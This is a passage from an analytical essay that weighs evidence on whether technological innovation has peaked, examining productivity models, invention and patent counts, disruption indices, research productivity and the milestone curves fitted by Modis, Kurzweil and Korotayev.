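Before the Second World War, the yearly swings in American productivity growth were about three times as large in percentage terms as afterwards, but in absolute terms they hardly changed. A model that assumes constant percentage swings will therefore do badly even if its trend is right. To account for this, Jones and colleagues let the size of the swings change three times in both models, and the additive model still did better.

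The breaks limit what anyone can conclude about the longer run, because a few straight pieces, each steeper than the last, can trace almost any upward curve. Philippon suggests that each year has roughly a 0.5 to 1 per cent chance of a new break, with the new yearly addition proportional to the level reached by then. Growth under this process compounds over many centuries. Jones and colleagues concede that they could not reject a model with milder upward curvature than the exponential, and in the abstract of a later version they call American growth "conditionally additive". The data are good evidence against constant percentage growth over the past few decades, but they cannot show that the absolute rate has peaked, because another break like that of the 1930s would push it to a new high.

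### Changing the scale moves the peak

Philippon's result also depends on how one writes down productivity. Instead of multiplying all output by A, one can multiply only the labour by a factor B:

Y = C^α·(BL)^(1−α), where B = A^(1/(1−α))

Both equations describe the same economy, with the same output in every year. With α at 0.3, B is A raised to the power of about 1.43, so if A follows a straight line, B curves upwards. In the American data, A is close to straight if it includes the gains from better education, while B is close to straight if those gains count as an improvement in labour instead. Philippon sees no clear statistical reason to prefer either description.

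This is a general problem. Let y = f(x) be any new scale on which a higher x still means a higher y. Differentiating twice gives

y″ = f′(x)·x″ + f″(x)·(x′)²

When the absolute rate of x peaks, x″ is zero, but y″ is zero only if the scale is straight at that point. A scale that curves upwards, such as the square of x, delays the peak, while one that flattens out, such as the square root, brings it forward.

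The logistic curve shows how far the choice of measure can move the date of the peak. If knowledge x follows that curve with ceiling K, and someone reports x to the power p instead, the absolute rate of the reported figure peaks when x = pK/(p + 1). This is a third of the ceiling for the square root, half for x itself, and two-thirds for the square. Knowledge takes two of its early doubling times to rise from one-third to two-thirds of the ceiling, which is 40 years if it doubled every 20 years at first. The peak can be arbitrarily close to the ceiling if p is large enough, or to the start if p is small enough.

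The logarithm is the limiting case at the lower end. If y = log x (the natural logarithm), then y′ = x′/x = g, so the absolute rate of log x is the relative rate of x. Choosing between relative and absolute rates therefore amounts to choosing between a logarithmic and an ordinary scale for technology, and these are only two of infinitely many scales. The choice between Elo points and odds of winning in chess was similar. Sandberg describes a similar effect for AI. If machine intelligence grew by a constant amount each year but people perceived it on an exponential scale, it would seem to stand still for a long time and then leap past them.

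The relative rate is more robust in one respect, because raising x to the power p multiplies its relative rate by p in every year and leaves the date of the peak unchanged. The productivity slowdown in percentage terms therefore appears whether one uses A or B. But the relative rate, unlike the absolute rate, needs a true zero. A list of inventions that starts in 1800 has enormous percentage growth in its first years because it begins empty. Adding all the inventions from before 1800 would not change the yearly numbers, but it could move the peak in percentage growth by a century.

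### Which rate matters?

The relative rate probably reflects how people feel gains in material living standards better than the absolute rate does. An extra $1,560 a year is an increase of almost 8 per cent for a worker who produces $20,000, but under 2 per cent for one who produces $100,000. Economists often assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, in which case the yearly gain in satisfaction depends on the percentage increase in income.

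Novelty is different because a person's memory and attention do not grow with the stock of technology. Learning to use ten new tools in a year is hardly easier when a million older tools already exist. If a singularity is a time when people struggle to keep up, the absolute rate, the number of new things per year, seems the better guide, provided that the new things reach them. Most inventions never do, and specialists see only those in their own field.

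Whether the relative or the absolute rate better reflects the strain on an institution depends on whether the institution can grow. The world added about as many people in 1963 as it does now, but it had far fewer teachers, doctors and builders to provide for them, so the percentage gives a better idea of the strain. A legislature's capacity, like a single person's, stays about the same. It has roughly as many members and sitting days as two generations ago, so if every important new technology needs a law, its workload rises with the number of those technologies.

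The case for using percentages is strongest when growth compounds. A population with steady birth and death rates grows by a constant percentage, so if the percentage falls, birth or death rates have changed. But if discoveries merely add up, the percentage falls every year even if people keep making discoveries at the same speed. Philippon and the textbooks disagree about whether steady progress compounds or adds up, and that has to be settled before anyone can call a falling percentage a slowdown.

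The absolute rate seems the better choice for the peak definition in principle. It matches the inflection point that Sandberg identifies with the Extropians' singularity, and it doesn't put the fastest progress at the dawn of technology when growth is logistic. But it gives a meaningful date only if one unit of x is worth about as much as another. A person added to the population in 1963 counts the same as one added today, but a point on a productivity index has no such fixed meaning, since economists could have chosen B instead of A. Dating the peak of innovation by its absolute rate therefore requires something to count, such as inventions or patents, and a reason to think that early and late ones are worth the same.

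## Do records of inventions and patents show that innovation has already peaked?

The number of important inventions per person peaked in 1873, according to the best-known study of the question, but the total number of inventions kept rising for about another hundred years. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, also estimated that humanity had already gone about 85 per cent of the way to the limit of technology.

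### Huebner's count

Huebner took his data from *The History of Science and Technology* (2004), in which Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans list 8,583 important events. He counted the 7,198 that came after the Dark Ages, year by year from 1453 to 2003, and divided each year's count by the world's population.

He wanted to decide between two models. If technology has no limit, each invention gives people more to build on, so the average person should invent at an ever faster rate. The other model has an economic limit, where further technologies are possible but not worth their cost. (His example is a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic.) In that case, with a constant population, the rate of invention traces a bell curve that peaks halfway to the limit, much as on Sandberg's logistic curve for knowledge. Because the population grew, Huebner let the bell become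 taller and narrower as the number of people, P, increased:

r = k₁P^k₂ · exp(−k₃[P^k₂(t − μ)]²)

Here r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is in billions and t is the year. The best fit has k₁ = 15.11, k₂ = 0.3078, k₃ = 0.00001732 and μ = 1832. The fitted curve peaks in 1873 at about 16 events per year per billion people. In 2024 it drops below three, which was the highest rate of the Dark Ages. The limit is the total number of events that the formula predicts, past and future. By this estimate, technology reached 85 per cent of the limit in 2004, and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038.

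The date of 1873 is approximate. The highest ten-year average in the data is around 1845, and the fitted curve is so flat at the top that it stays within about 2 per cent of its maximum from 1840 to 1900. The data also have an earlier, smaller peak in Newton's time, and Huebner noticed that the rate tended to fall during major wars.

Huebner's figure of 85 per cent is weaker still, because it relies on a bell curve, which has to fall after it rises. He compared this curve only with exponential growth, and not with a steady number of inventions per year, which would resemble the linear growth that Philippon found in productivity. If people made 40 important inventions every year while the population doubled, the rate per person would halve even if technology were nowhere near a limit.

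### What dividing by population does

The rate per person falls whenever the number of inventions grows more slowly than the number of people. In 1963, when population growth peaked, inventions had to increase by 2.3 per cent a year to keep the rate per person constant. So the population boom accounts for much of the decline. Huebner says that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population increased by a larger proportion.

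Multiplying his formula by the population gives the total number of events per year.

| Year | Population (billions) | Events per billion people | Total events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 1.3 | 15.9 | 21 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 15.7 | 26 |
| 1950 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 34 |
| 1980 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 41 |
| 2004 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 34 |

By Huebner's formula, the total number of events a year peaks around 1980, at twice the number for 1873. Even this later peak may come more from the shape of the curve than from the data. *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005), a *New Scientist* article about the study, gives the rate at the time as seven events a year per billion people. With more than six billion people alive, that is over 40 a year, so the total had hardly fallen, if at all.

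Both versions of the count are legitimate, but they measure different things. Events per person measure how hard it is for an average person to produce something new, which is how Huebner interprets them. He also considers dividing by world GDP per head, which increased 9.6-fold in the twentieth century while population increased 3.8-fold, and notes that the decline would then be 2.55 times as large. But this makes the figure even more a measure of efficiency, and the peak definition concerns the rate of innovation, which can rise while efficiency falls.

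Other writers can easily miss the distinction between total innovations and innovations per person. *The Innovation Paradox* (2023) cites Huebner for a decline in breakthrough inventions based on a count of notable innovations, but doesn't mention that he divided the count by population. Huebner himself made the distinction when he told Adler that he was not predicting a return of the Dark Ages in 2024, since a much larger population would still produce far more innovations a year than medieval people did.

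### The replies

The journal that published the study also printed replies by Theodore Modis, by the futurist Joseph Coates and by John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change. Huebner answered in 2005 and 2006. In a later review of the evidence, *Are we living in a time of particularly rapid social change?*, Kavanagh, Lightfoot and Lilley (2021) sum up the critics' case in two points: nobody can measure innovation objectively, and adjusting for population distorts the results. They think these criticisms have some merit.

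Kurzweil told Adler that Bunch and Hellemans's list was arbitrary and therefore could not give meaningful results. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that in 2012 a researcher named Woodley compared Huebner's figures with those in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, which were compiled separately and for another purpose, and found a correlation of 0.865. This makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from the tastes of Bunch and Hellemans alone. But Murray's inventory ends in 1950, so it cannot confirm the decline after that, and two series that both rise for four centuries will correlate well even if they diverge at the end. The comparison also cannot rule out a bias that all historians share. If they take decades to recognise which inventions mattered, every such list will include too few recent ones.

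The events also differ in importance. Huebner accepted this but thought a list was still useful if its editors applied the same criteria throughout. He added that weighting the events would make the decline steeper, because more of the recent ones are mere improvements. Bunch and Hellemans list 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, for example. He may be right about the effect of weighting, but the example also casts doubt on the consistency he relies on, because the editors are unlikely to have included early steamship voyages as generously.

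The rate of innovation per person also depends on who is in the population. The abstract of Modis (2005), *Discussion of Huebner Article*, describes the issue as a decline in innovation-producing individuals as a percentage of the world's population. That is different from claiming that inventors have less left to find. If most population growth takes place in countries where few people have the schooling or money to invent, the world average falls even if inventors everywhere are as productive as before. Huebner recognised this problem, which was one reason he turned to American patents.

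Smart accepted the figures but thought they left out innovation within larger systems. His example in Adler's article is a modern car, which takes an enormous amount of computation to design, supply and build, none of which appears in a chronicle of inventions. Huebner replied that an innovation too obscure for the chroniclers to notice is probably a minor event, whether humans or machines produced it. This reply seems to overlook the combined effect of minor innovations. A list of events can record the first car more easily than a thousand small changes that together make cars much safer, even if the small changes save more lives.

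The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler proposed tracking capabilities, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, instead of using lists. He said that some of these have grown exponentially and some have not. This method doesn't depend on editors' choices, but someone would still have to decide how much each capability counts toward a single rate, since progress in transport speed could have peaked in one decade and progress in computing cost in another.

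### Patents per head

Huebner's second series divides the number of patents granted to US residents each year by the US population. It doesn't require anyone to judge which patents are important, and it uses the population of a single industrial country. The ten-year averages peak around 1915 (Huebner's text says 1916).

The later part of this series is much less favourable to him. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, notes that the rate had halved by 1985 but was back to 75 per cent of its 1915 level by 1999. Smart found in more recent figures that it had reached 95 per cent. A rate that halves and then recovers almost fully within about two decades looks more like two waves than a bell curve, and the second wave had not clearly ended.

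The total number of patents has no early peak. *The Rise of American Ingenuity* fits a trend to all patents filed at the US patent office since 1880 and finds growth of about 1.5 per cent a year over the twentieth century. The US population grew by roughly 1.4 per cent a year from 1880 to 2000, so filings per head had almost no long-run trend, unlike the grants to residents that Huebner used.

Neither series is a good measure of how inventive people were, because the number of patents also depends on law and business strategy. The Adam Smith Institute warns that patent laws changed a lot over the period. Patent counts can also misrepresent how inventive firms are, since one firm may file fifty patents around a single product to keep rivals away, while another keeps its best process secret and files none.

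### Finding the breakthroughs by computer

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) tried to identify important patents without relying on historians. They compared the wording of each American patent with that of earlier and later ones. A patent that resembles few earlier patents but many later ones probably introduced something that others took up. They therefore measured importance by dividing a patent's similarity to later patents by its similarity to earlier ones, and counted the top tenth as breakthroughs.

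The resulting index covers 1840 to 2010 and has three waves. Electricity and transport drove the first in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity drove the second in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications drove the third, which began after 1980. The first wave fits Huebner's golden age fairly well, but the later two don't fit a single bell curve that peaks in 1873. The index also predicts productivity in the whole economy, in individual sectors and in firms, which is some evidence that it measures more than fashions in wording.

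The method can only be used to assess a patent once later ones exist, so its results are always some years behind. Technical vocabulary changes over a century and a half, and scans of old patents contain errors, so comparing a patent from 1880 with one from 1990 is much harder than comparing two from the same year. Like any patent measure, the method also misses unpatented inventions.

### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

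In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that scientific papers and patents break with earlier work less than they used to. They studied 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents, and gave each a score called the CD index:

CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. If all these works cite the paper but none of its references, it scores 1 and counts as disruptive; if they all cite both, it scores −1 and counts as consolidating. With a = 60, b = 20 and c = 20, the score is 0.4.

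The average score fell by more than 90 per cent for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90 per cent for patents between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. Much of the fall in papers came early. In the regressions of the 2021 preprint *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, the average was 0.16 below its 1945 level by 1954 and 0.17 below it in 1960. Research practice can hardly have changed so much in nine years and then so little in the next six, which is a reason to check the records.

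Critics have found two ways in which records could create an apparent decline. Holst and colleagues blamed one of these, papers with no recorded references. For such a paper, b and c are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. If missing references are more common in older records, the early averages are too high. Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). Using the critics' data, measure and regression model, they still found a decline about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

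Petersen and colleagues pointed to citation inflation, the tendency of papers to cite more and more works. Suppose that in the example above, longer reference lists bring in another 100 papers that cite only the old references. Then c rises from 20 to 120 and the score falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although the paper has influenced the same people. After controlling for such effects in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, Petersen's team found trends no larger than noise. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, object that this period comes after the steepest decline, and that leaving out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations may have removed disruptive work.

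Wu and colleagues, who include Park, Leahey and Funk, list 105 studies of the question, and a large majority report a decline. Many of the studies draw on the same few databases and share whatever faults those have, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be. The studies that use no citations are more valuable. In one, the average disruptive potential of American patents, judged from their text, fell to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others find declines among car models, mobile phones and Japanese woodblock prints. But a single product or art form may well become less disruptive as it matures, while disruptive work moves to a new one. The exceptions fit this pattern. Disruptiveness rose in AI research after 2014 and in economics papers related to machine learning after 2010, and highly disruptive patents became more common again after 2008, especially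 in information technology.

Even if the decline is real, it isn't a peak in the rate of innovation, because an average over papers doesn't measure how many there are. Li and colleagues (2025) studied 41 million papers. The share with a positive score fell from nearly 50 per cent in 1965 to under 20 per cent in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers each year stayed about the same. Science may be adding ordinary papers to a steady flow of exceptional ones, in which case the absolute rate of disruptive discovery has been flat for sixty years, much like Philippon's productivity additions.

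The reason for the decline also matters. Wu and colleagues mention a study of a US patent law that took effect in 2000, after which the proportion of non-disruptive patents increased substantially. Another study finds that patents from inventors in their twenties are far more disruptive than those from inventors in their sixties and seventies, and that the inventor workforce is ageing. Neither the law nor the ageing workforce has anything to do with technology approaching a limit, and the effects of either could reverse.

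### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) defined research productivity as the percentage growth of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is computer chips. Crawford writes in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, which means research productivity halved about every ten years. Across the American economy, Bloom and colleagues found that it halved about every thirteen years.

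Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reviewed the work that followed and found considerable agreement that steady research effort does not bring steady percentage gains. *The Innovation Paradox* mentions that inventors are getting older when they make their first invention and that the average inventor is producing fewer patents. One would expect both trends if people must learn more before they can add anything new.

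The main problem with the measure is that it uses percentages. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research grew 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per year for each researcher rose more than 150,000-fold. Chip research became far more productive in absolute terms, even though it became far less productive in relative terms. The absolute figure is no better as a measure of progress, since nobody values every transistor equally, but it shows how much the decline depends on the choice of rate.

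A little algebra shows when falling research productivity would lead to a peak. Suppose percentage growth per researcher falls as the level of technology x rises, in proportion to x^(−β). With L researchers and a constant θ, the two rates are

g = θLx^(−β) and x′ = θLx^(1−β)

With a constant number of researchers and a positive β, the relative rate falls. The absolute rate keeps rising if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1 and falls if β is above 1. For chips, research grew 18-fold while the level grew three-million-fold, which implies a β of about 0.2, so even a fixed number of researchers would have added more transistors each year than the year before. For the productivity of the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of about 3, so the absolute rate would start to fall as soon as the number of researchers stopped growing. That estimate is subject to all the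 doubts about measured productivity, including the choice between A and B.

Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, objects to treating the decline as the start of stagnation. He argues that ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, yet progress accelerated because the number of people searching and the quality of their tools grew faster than the difficulty. New fields, such as computing, also open up as old ones run out. This is a good argument against inferring a past peak from falling output per researcher, since total output can still rise.

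It is less reassuring about the future, as Crawford acknowledges. Researchers are still only a fraction of a percent of the population, so their number could grow for a long time, but not forever. In Jones's model, percentage growth falls towards zero if the population levels off and nothing replaces the missing researchers. Crawford suggests that machines that do research themselves could be one replacement. Huebner had also named artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again, and allowed that the limit in his data might be that of the human brain rather than of technology.

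The table lists the measures by what they count. The average disruption score and research productivity are highest at or near the start of their records, so their true peaks may have come earlier.

| Measure | Unit | Date of any peak | Total, per person or per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important events | Events per year per billion people | 1873 on the fitted curve; around 1845 in the data | Per person |
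| The same events, undivided | Events per year | About 1980 on the fitted curve; unclear in the data | Total |
| US patents granted to residents | Patents per year per million people | About 1915; 95% regained by 2005 | Per person |
| US patents filed | Patents per year | None in the twentieth-century trend | Total |
| Breakthrough patents identified from text | Breakthroughs per year, relative to population | Waves in the 1880s, the 1920s–30s and after 1980 | Per person |
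| Disruption score | Average CD index | 1945 for papers, 1980 for patents | None of these; an average per paper or patent |
| Highly disruptive papers | Papers per year | None; roughly stable since 1965 | Total |
| Research productivity | Percentage growth per researcher | 1971 for chips; 1930s for the US economy | Per researcher |

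## Do the milestones of history put the peak in our own time?

The turning points of history come closer and closer together until the twentieth century. The trend since then is harder to judge because the answer depends on the last few events on the list and on who chose them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis concluded that the frequency of turning points had peaked around 1990. Kurzweil used the same list to argue that they would keep coming closer together.

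Milestones may avoid the problem that inventions and patents differ so much in value. If a list contains only the most important events, they may be similar enough to count equally.

### From dates to a curve

Modis collected 302 dates from thirteen lists of major events. His sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a list that the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer drew up for him. The dates fell into clusters, and he treated the peak of each cluster as one "canonical" milestone, which gave him 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet.

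Nobody has an agreed way to measure how much complexity an event adds to the world, so he defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, their importance is a constant, I, and

ΔCᵢ = I/ΔTᵢ

Here ΔCᵢ is the complexity that milestone i adds and ΔTᵢ is the number of years until the next milestone. The table shows this calculation for the most recent milestones, with I set to 1 and dates from *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024).

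| Milestone | Date | Years until the next | Complexity jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing, scientific method | 1461 | 316 | 0.003 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1777 | 123 | 0.008 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 50 | 0.020 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 0.022 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | Unknown | Unknown |

By this measure the Industrial Revolution added about two and a half times as much complexity as the Renaissance, but only because the next milestone followed sooner. The complexity jump just measures the number of milestones per year, so a peak in complexity growth means that equally important milestones were closest together at that time.

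### Logistic or exponential?

Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the 27 jumps he could calculate. On the exponential curve, each jump is a little more than twice the one before, while on the logistic curve the jumps grow and then shrink. He plotted both curves against the number of the milestone instead of its date, because no ordinary time scale can show both billions of years and decades.

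Because of that choice, his exponential is hyperbolic growth in calendar years, with each gap between milestones a little less than half as long as the last. It puts the next milestone 13.4 years after the Internet, the three after that at further intervals of 6.3, 3 and 1.4 years, and all future milestones within 26 years of the Internet.

The logistic curve peaks around 1990, and its next gaps between milestones are 38, 45 and 69 years. The pace stays above half its maximum from about 1900 to 2146, so the peak would be about 250 years wide.

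Modis preferred the logistic partly because it fitted better, with a "confidence level" of 70 per cent against 30 for the exponential. Each figure is the chance of seeing at least as much scatter as he found if that curve were correct, not the chance that the curve is correct. By that standard, both curves are acceptable. He also thought the exponential defied common sense, because it implied that people still alive in 2026 would have witnessed all the change that could ever happen.

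The better fit comes mainly from one gap between milestones. The exponential curve puts about 29 years between the 1950 milestone and the next, but Modis's list has 45. If he had counted the personal computer of the late 1970s as a milestone, the exponential would have fitted about as well. He also had to guess the margin of error for the latest milestones, because each rested on only one entry.

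### What Kurzweil did with the list

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted Modis's milestones, leaving out the Big Bang, as part of his case for a singularity around 2045. On his chart, the time to the next event shrinks along a nearly straight line toward the present, and he expected the acceleration to continue. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that, on these data, the accumulated complexity could be either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence leading to a singularity.

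In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) objected that every exponential in nature eventually turns out to be an S-curve. Kurzweil replied, in a response published with the chapter, that he had made the same point. He argued that a single technology, such as the shrinking of transistors, levels off but another then takes over, and that computing had already passed through several such changes without slowing down. Modis thought that a chain of small S-curves must lie within a larger one, which also levels off. Kurzweil accepted that physics limits computation but put the limit trillions of times above the present level.

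So they agree that a ceiling exists but disagree about how far away it is. The milestones do little to resolve this, since a logistic curve far below its ceiling looks like an exponential. Kurzweil's best evidence, the long rise in calculations per second per dollar, doesn't resolve it either. Computing could keep getting cheaper at the same rate while milestones became rarer, if each one required far more computing than the last.

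### Has the exponential failed?

The two curves at least give different forecasts. By the 2024 paper, the exponential implied five further milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and Modis counted none. The logistic puts the next two at about 2033 and 2078. (In 2002 he had given 2038 and 2083, apparently because he counted the years from 2000 instead of from the Internet milestone in 1995.)

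This is good evidence against the exponential but weak evidence for a peak. The last two gaps between milestones were 50 and 45 years, and at that pace the next milestone would come in the early 2040s. The absence of a new milestone by 2024 therefore fits a steady pace as well as a decline. Modis himself wrote in 2002 that complexity had grown at a "rather constant rate" during the twentieth century.

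His count soon rose above zero. The 2024 paper, which grew out of a talk he gave in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, suggested that achievements in AI, robotics and other fields might together form the milestone of 2033. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) already counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates it to 2023, a decade earlier than the logistic forecast predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential one did.

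The 2026 paper uses a new list of fourteen human milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. The gap between the Internet and AI is 28 years, the shortest on the list, while the two gaps before it were 46 years each. By Modis's formula, the latest jump he can calculate is therefore the largest so far. His new bell curve fits the data well and peaks between the Internet and AI, in about 2015. But the falling side of the curve is all forecast, beginning with a milestone in about 2050. Adding one event has moved the peak by about 25 years and removed any sign of a decline from the data.

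### Who decides what counts?

Modis says Nobel laureates and other reputable sources support his choices. That makes the lists less arbitrary, but he still decides when a new milestone has occurred, and he has no written rule for what qualifies. A fairer test would set the criteria in advance and leave the judgement to people who don't know which dates would fit each curve.

Someone once told Modis that Facebook was as important as the Internet and belonged on his list, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would remember either. In 2012 he still argued that the lack of a candidate for a new milestone was informative, because people had recognised the importance of nuclear energy before it arrived and that of the Internet while it was spreading. AI is an awkward case for this argument, because in one paper he found no milestone and in the next he dated one to 2023.

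Milestones need not be improvements, either. Boyer's list ended with two future events, the devastation of species and the environment by humans and then the disappearance of humans. Modis left them out of his 2002 analysis because they were speculative. In 2024 he suggested that some scientists might find them more plausible for 2033 and 2078 than a technological singularity. He also suggested teleportation or the creation of life as a more positive alternative for 2078. We can learn very little about technological progress from a forecast that either extinction or teleportation could fulfil.

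### Complexity as the rate of change of entropy

Modis also has a theoretical reason to expect a decline. He defines entropy, S, as the information content of a system, or roughly its disorder. Complexity, C, is the system's capacity to take in information at a given time, or how hard the system is to describe. He then proposes that complexity behaves like the rate of change of entropy:

C = dS/dt

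The standard example is a cup of coffee with cream. The cup is easy to describe at first, when the cream lies on top, and again at the end, when the two have mixed completely. In between, while entropy is growing fastest, it is full of swirls and hard to describe. Scott Aaronson, the physicist Sean Carroll and a colleague simulated this process and found that complexity rose and then fell. If entropy follows an S-curve up to a ceiling, complexity must trace a bell curve, as the absolute rate does on any logistic curve.

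The equation follows from the definitions Modis chose, as he acknowledges, so it isn't independent evidence for a peak. In addition, the coffee argument is about a closed system, whereas the Earth constantly receives energy from the Sun. Someone who keeps replacing some of the mixed coffee with fresh coffee and cream can keep the swirls going. Modis accepts that the world described by his milestones is an open system, and in 2026 he added that the relationship doesn't hold rigorously in every case.

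Even if the analogy holds, it implies only that complexity must fall at some point, and the date comes from the milestones. Because a logistic curve is symmetrical, Modis inferred from his 1990 midpoint that the universe will last roughly another 15 billion years. It seems far-fetched that the timing of the transistor and the Internet could reveal the lifespan of the universe, which is a reason to doubt that one curve describes both.

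### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run social change, approached the same list with different mathematics. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, divided 1 by each gap to get the number of milestones per year, y, and fitted a curve to the result:

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

Here t is the calendar year, and each gap is slightly less than half the time left until 2029. The Industrial Revolution came 252 years before 2029, so the formula puts the next milestone 123 years later, the same gap as on Modis's list. The curve accounts for 99.89 per cent of the variation in the pace of milestones over ten billion years. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil was wrong to call this hyperbolic pattern exponential.

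He then did the same for a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, which runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. The result was almost identical:

y = 1.886/(2027 − t)

This time the curve accounts for 99.91 per cent of the variation. Panov and Modis worked without knowing of each other, and their original reference lists had no source in common. Only one milestone appears in both men's lists of milestones with more or less the same name and date. Korotayev had strong doubts about how both men chose and dated their milestones, and he began to take their work seriously only when he saw how closely the two equations agreed.

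He does not expect an explosion in the late 2020s. World population stopped following a similar curve in the early 1970s, and he thinks the pace of milestones has begun to slow in the same way. He interprets the date of the mathematical singularity as an inflection point, after which global change will slow over the long term. Under the peak definition, the singularity would be either a few years away or already past.

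The formula doesn't support the second half of this interpretation, because it contains only acceleration. Korotayev infers the slowdown from population data and other signs of slower growth. Since the pace can't become infinite, it must depart from the curve before 2029, but that could happen in 1970 or in 2028, and the pace could then level off instead of falling.

Starting from the Internet in 1995, the formula puts further milestones at about 2012, 2020 and 2024, but Modis's latest list has only one, AI. On that count, the pace of milestones has dropped below the hyperbola. It is still faster than in the twentieth century, so the shortfall does not amount to a peak.

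### Would a list from any century look the same?

Recent events are easier to remember than distant ones, and this alone could produce a hyperbola. Suppose a chronicler in 1500 lists events that happened 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years earlier, because the past seems emptier the further back he looks. Each gap is half the time left until 1500, so the list fits y = 2/(1500 − t) exactly, and the pace of history appears to become infinite in 1500. Both of Korotayev's equations have a numerator close to 2, and both of his dates lie within about three decades of the year 2000, when Modis and Panov were compiling their lists.

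Modis raised this possibility in 2012, in an afterthought where he played "Devil's Advocate" against his own work. If importance fades with distance in time, he wrote, that alone could explain the exponential pattern. His method may have added to the effect, because he identified the 28 milestones by sorting dates into intervals that get longer further back in time. Sagan's calendar has a similar fault. It divides the history of the universe into months and, near the end, into seconds, and Sagan seems to have looked for something to put in each slot.

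People can also take time to recognize a milestone, which may have affected Huebner's data. A list with both problems would show milestones crowding together for thousands of years and then thinning out shortly before its author's time, so it would suggest a recent peak whatever century its author lived in.

Memory probably doesn't explain all of the acceleration. Geologists date the early milestones from rocks and fossils. World population also grew at an increasing relative rate until the 1960s, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to choose which events were important. But a real acceleration up to the twentieth century is compatible with a peak in 1960, a peak in 2060 or no peak.

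The agreement between the lists is also less impressive than it seems from the number of sources. One of Modis's thirteen lists was his own, and he admits that the other twelve influenced it. He had to supply the dates for Boyer's list, and another list came from material that a biology professor had posted for a class. Of the other twelve, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and its format made it unreliable there. Modis therefore relied mainly on his own choices for the period in which he found the peak.

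### The date depends on the last few points

A near-perfect fit over billions of years provides almost no evidence for a date to the nearest decade. *Homo sapiens* appears on Modis's list 555,000 years ago, and moving the singularity by a century changes the time between them by about 0.02 per cent. Only the most recent gaps between milestones can determine the date. The last gap in Panov's series runs from the information revolution of 1950 to the events of 1991. Multiplying those 41 years by 1.886 and adding the result to 1950 gives 2027, Korotayev's date. If Panov had chosen the Moon landing of 1969 as his next turning point, the same calculation would give 1986, and the smartphone of 2007 would give 2057.

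Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto fitted both series again in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025). They got 2016 for Panov's list, give or take three years, and 2058 for Modis's, give or take eighteen. The 2058 date seems to rest on an error. Modis counted years back from 2000, but they count the same numbers back from 2020, which moves the Internet to 2015. With Modis's original dates, their method gives about 2038, and Korotayev's 2029 falls within the margin of error. Panov's list remains a problem because three methods have given 2004, 2016 and 2027 for the same events.

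| List | Method | Date | What the date means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coren, 13 events | Logistic, by Modis | About 1860 | Peak |
| Modis, 28 events | Logistic, by Modis | About 1990 | Peak |
| Modis, 14 events | Logistic, by Modis | About 2015 | Peak |
| Panov | Panov's own | 2004 | Pace becomes infinite |
| Panov | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 | Pace becomes infinite |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 | Pace becomes infinite |
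| Modis–Kurzweil | Korotayev | 2029 | Pace becomes infinite |
| Modis–Kurzweil | Bellina and colleagues, with Modis's dates | About 2038 ± 18 | Pace becomes infinite |

The first row comes from a test that Modis added to his 2002 paper, using thirteen transitions listed by Richard Coren. He called 1860 an exceptionally good match for 1990, given how few events the list had, but conceded that such agreement was partly luck. The two dates are close on the scale of the universe's history, but a gap of 130 years is large when the question is whether the peak came before electric light or after the personal computer. The 1860 date is also closer to Huebner's 1873 than to 1990.

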